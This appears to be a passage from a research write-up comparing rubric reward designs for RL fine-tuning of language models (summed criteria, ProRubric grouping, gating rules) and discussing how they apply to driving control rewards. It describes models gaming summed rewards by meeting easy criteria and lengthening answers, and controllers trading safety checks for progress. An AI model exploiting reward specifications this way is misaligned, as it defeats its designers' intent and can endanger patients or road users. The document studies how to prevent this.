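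The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, three times per setting, and had a judge model score their medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* uses HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubric. *Appropriateness* uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

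| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
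| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost and also improved coverage. With the larger model, appropriateness was 29.5 under the sum and 45.8 under ProRubric. Averaged over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, ProRubric scored higher than the sum by 1.3 points with the smaller model and 1.8 with the larger. It did slightly worse than the sum on ResearchQA, where good answers have broad coverage.

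ProRubric reduces compensation without removing it, because the grader still adds up the group scores. Medical answers averaged 9,800 characters under ProRubric, compared with 11,700 under the sum and 3,000 from the untrained model. Appropriateness also stayed well below the untrained level. Training the same model to copy a released set of well-scored answers gave higher appropriateness, at 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, the larger model lost 12 points on a science test after this imitation training.

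### Why a harsher rule did better

ProRubric's success seems to conflict with the case for graded rules. An answer that meets five of six criteria in a group gets no credit for them, yet training on this stricter reward produced better answers. Part of the explanation is that grading and grouping solve different problems. A graded rule changes how one quantity becomes a score, while grouping changes how several scores combine. When scores are simply summed, each criterion adds a fixed amount, so an optimizer learns to meet the easiest ones first.

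The table also suggests that the improvement does not come from harshness itself. Partial credit within each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single overall score from a judge that read the whole checklist. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, which also increases the penalty for missing one, did not help. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

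Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, can explain only part of the loss, because regrouping the criteria without changing a word recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Adding one criterion requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user also raised appropriateness, from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Some of that gain is expected, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Still, the gains from regrouping and from the new criterion largely add up, which suggests that the two changes address different faults.

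Other designs still sum the criterion scores but let certain failures override the sum. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed serious error cancels the credit for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. On tasks that combine images and text, this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training on checkable answers alone. It also changed what the grader checks and how, so the zero-reward rule may not explain the gain. *RUBAS* (2026) is the closest to grading control tasks, because it grades the actions of software agents almost entirely with programmed checks. If an agent breaks a strict criterion, that criterion's whole group receives a penalty score.

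Summing scores across criteria has two advantages over requiring every criterion to pass. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that partial credit lets training rank poor answers early on, when none is complete, and that independent judging errors average out over many criteria. ProRubric's single-group version shows the difficulty of ranking answers without partial credit. About two thirds of its groups of sampled answers received identical rewards and so gave the model no training signal. Judging errors do more harm to an all-or-nothing rule as the number of criteria grows. If a judge independently fails each of ten satisfied criteria 5 percent of the time, a sum loses 5 percent on average, but a rule that requires all ten rejects a perfect answer 40 percent of the time.

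### What this suggests for control tasks

None of these experiments involved a continuous controller, so applying their results to control is an inference. The clearest parallel is with PDMS, the NAVSIM driving score, which lets a planner compensate for a failed time-to-collision check by driving further. The rubric results suggest that increasing the weight on the safety check may not be the best fix. A designer could instead group requirements that protect people only when all are met. For example, a lane change is safe only if the gaps ahead and behind are both large enough, so a large gap ahead shouldn't earn credit when the gap behind is too small. Adding scores together still makes sense where the designer wants a trade-off, such as giving up a little comfort for a shorter trip.

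Grouping would not stop a controller from settling at a threshold. A rule that requires two gaps to exceed their minimums gives no extra credit for larger gaps, so a planner that favors speed would tend to keep both at the minimum. Multiplying graded scores avoids this flat region while keeping most of the benefit of grouping. If three safety scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, raising the weakest by 0.1 adds 0.081 to their product, while raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 0.018. In a plain average, either change would add 0.033. ProRubric's results with partial credit suggest that replacing pass/fail verdicts with graded scores need not bring compensation back, but nobody has tested this on a controller.

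Gates may work better in simulators than with judge models, because a simulator can usually measure a gap or a speed far more reliably than a judge model can assess a paragraph. But simulators also make mistakes, and a false alarm like those from NAVSIM's map errors reduces the whole score to zero. In both settings, gates can leave too little signal early in training. The four-legged robot that lost all future reward at any violation never learned to walk, and the single-group rubric left most groups of answers tied.

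Rubric Dropout transfers less easily to driving rewards. In a rubric, removing half the criteria shrinks all the model's possible rewards by about the same proportion, and GRPO cancels the change. A driving reward also includes progress, which a designer is unlikely to drop. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier examples faces a penalty of 8 for exceeding the limit of 10. An accurate vehicle stays at 10, because driving at 15 would gain only 5 points of progress. If the grader skips the speed check at random on half of the drives, the average penalty falls to 4, and driving at 15 becomes worthwhile. Doubling the penalty to 16 restores the original incentive, but then the average score is the same as without dropout. Any benefit would have to come from the added noise, and collision checks seem a poor place to try dropout.
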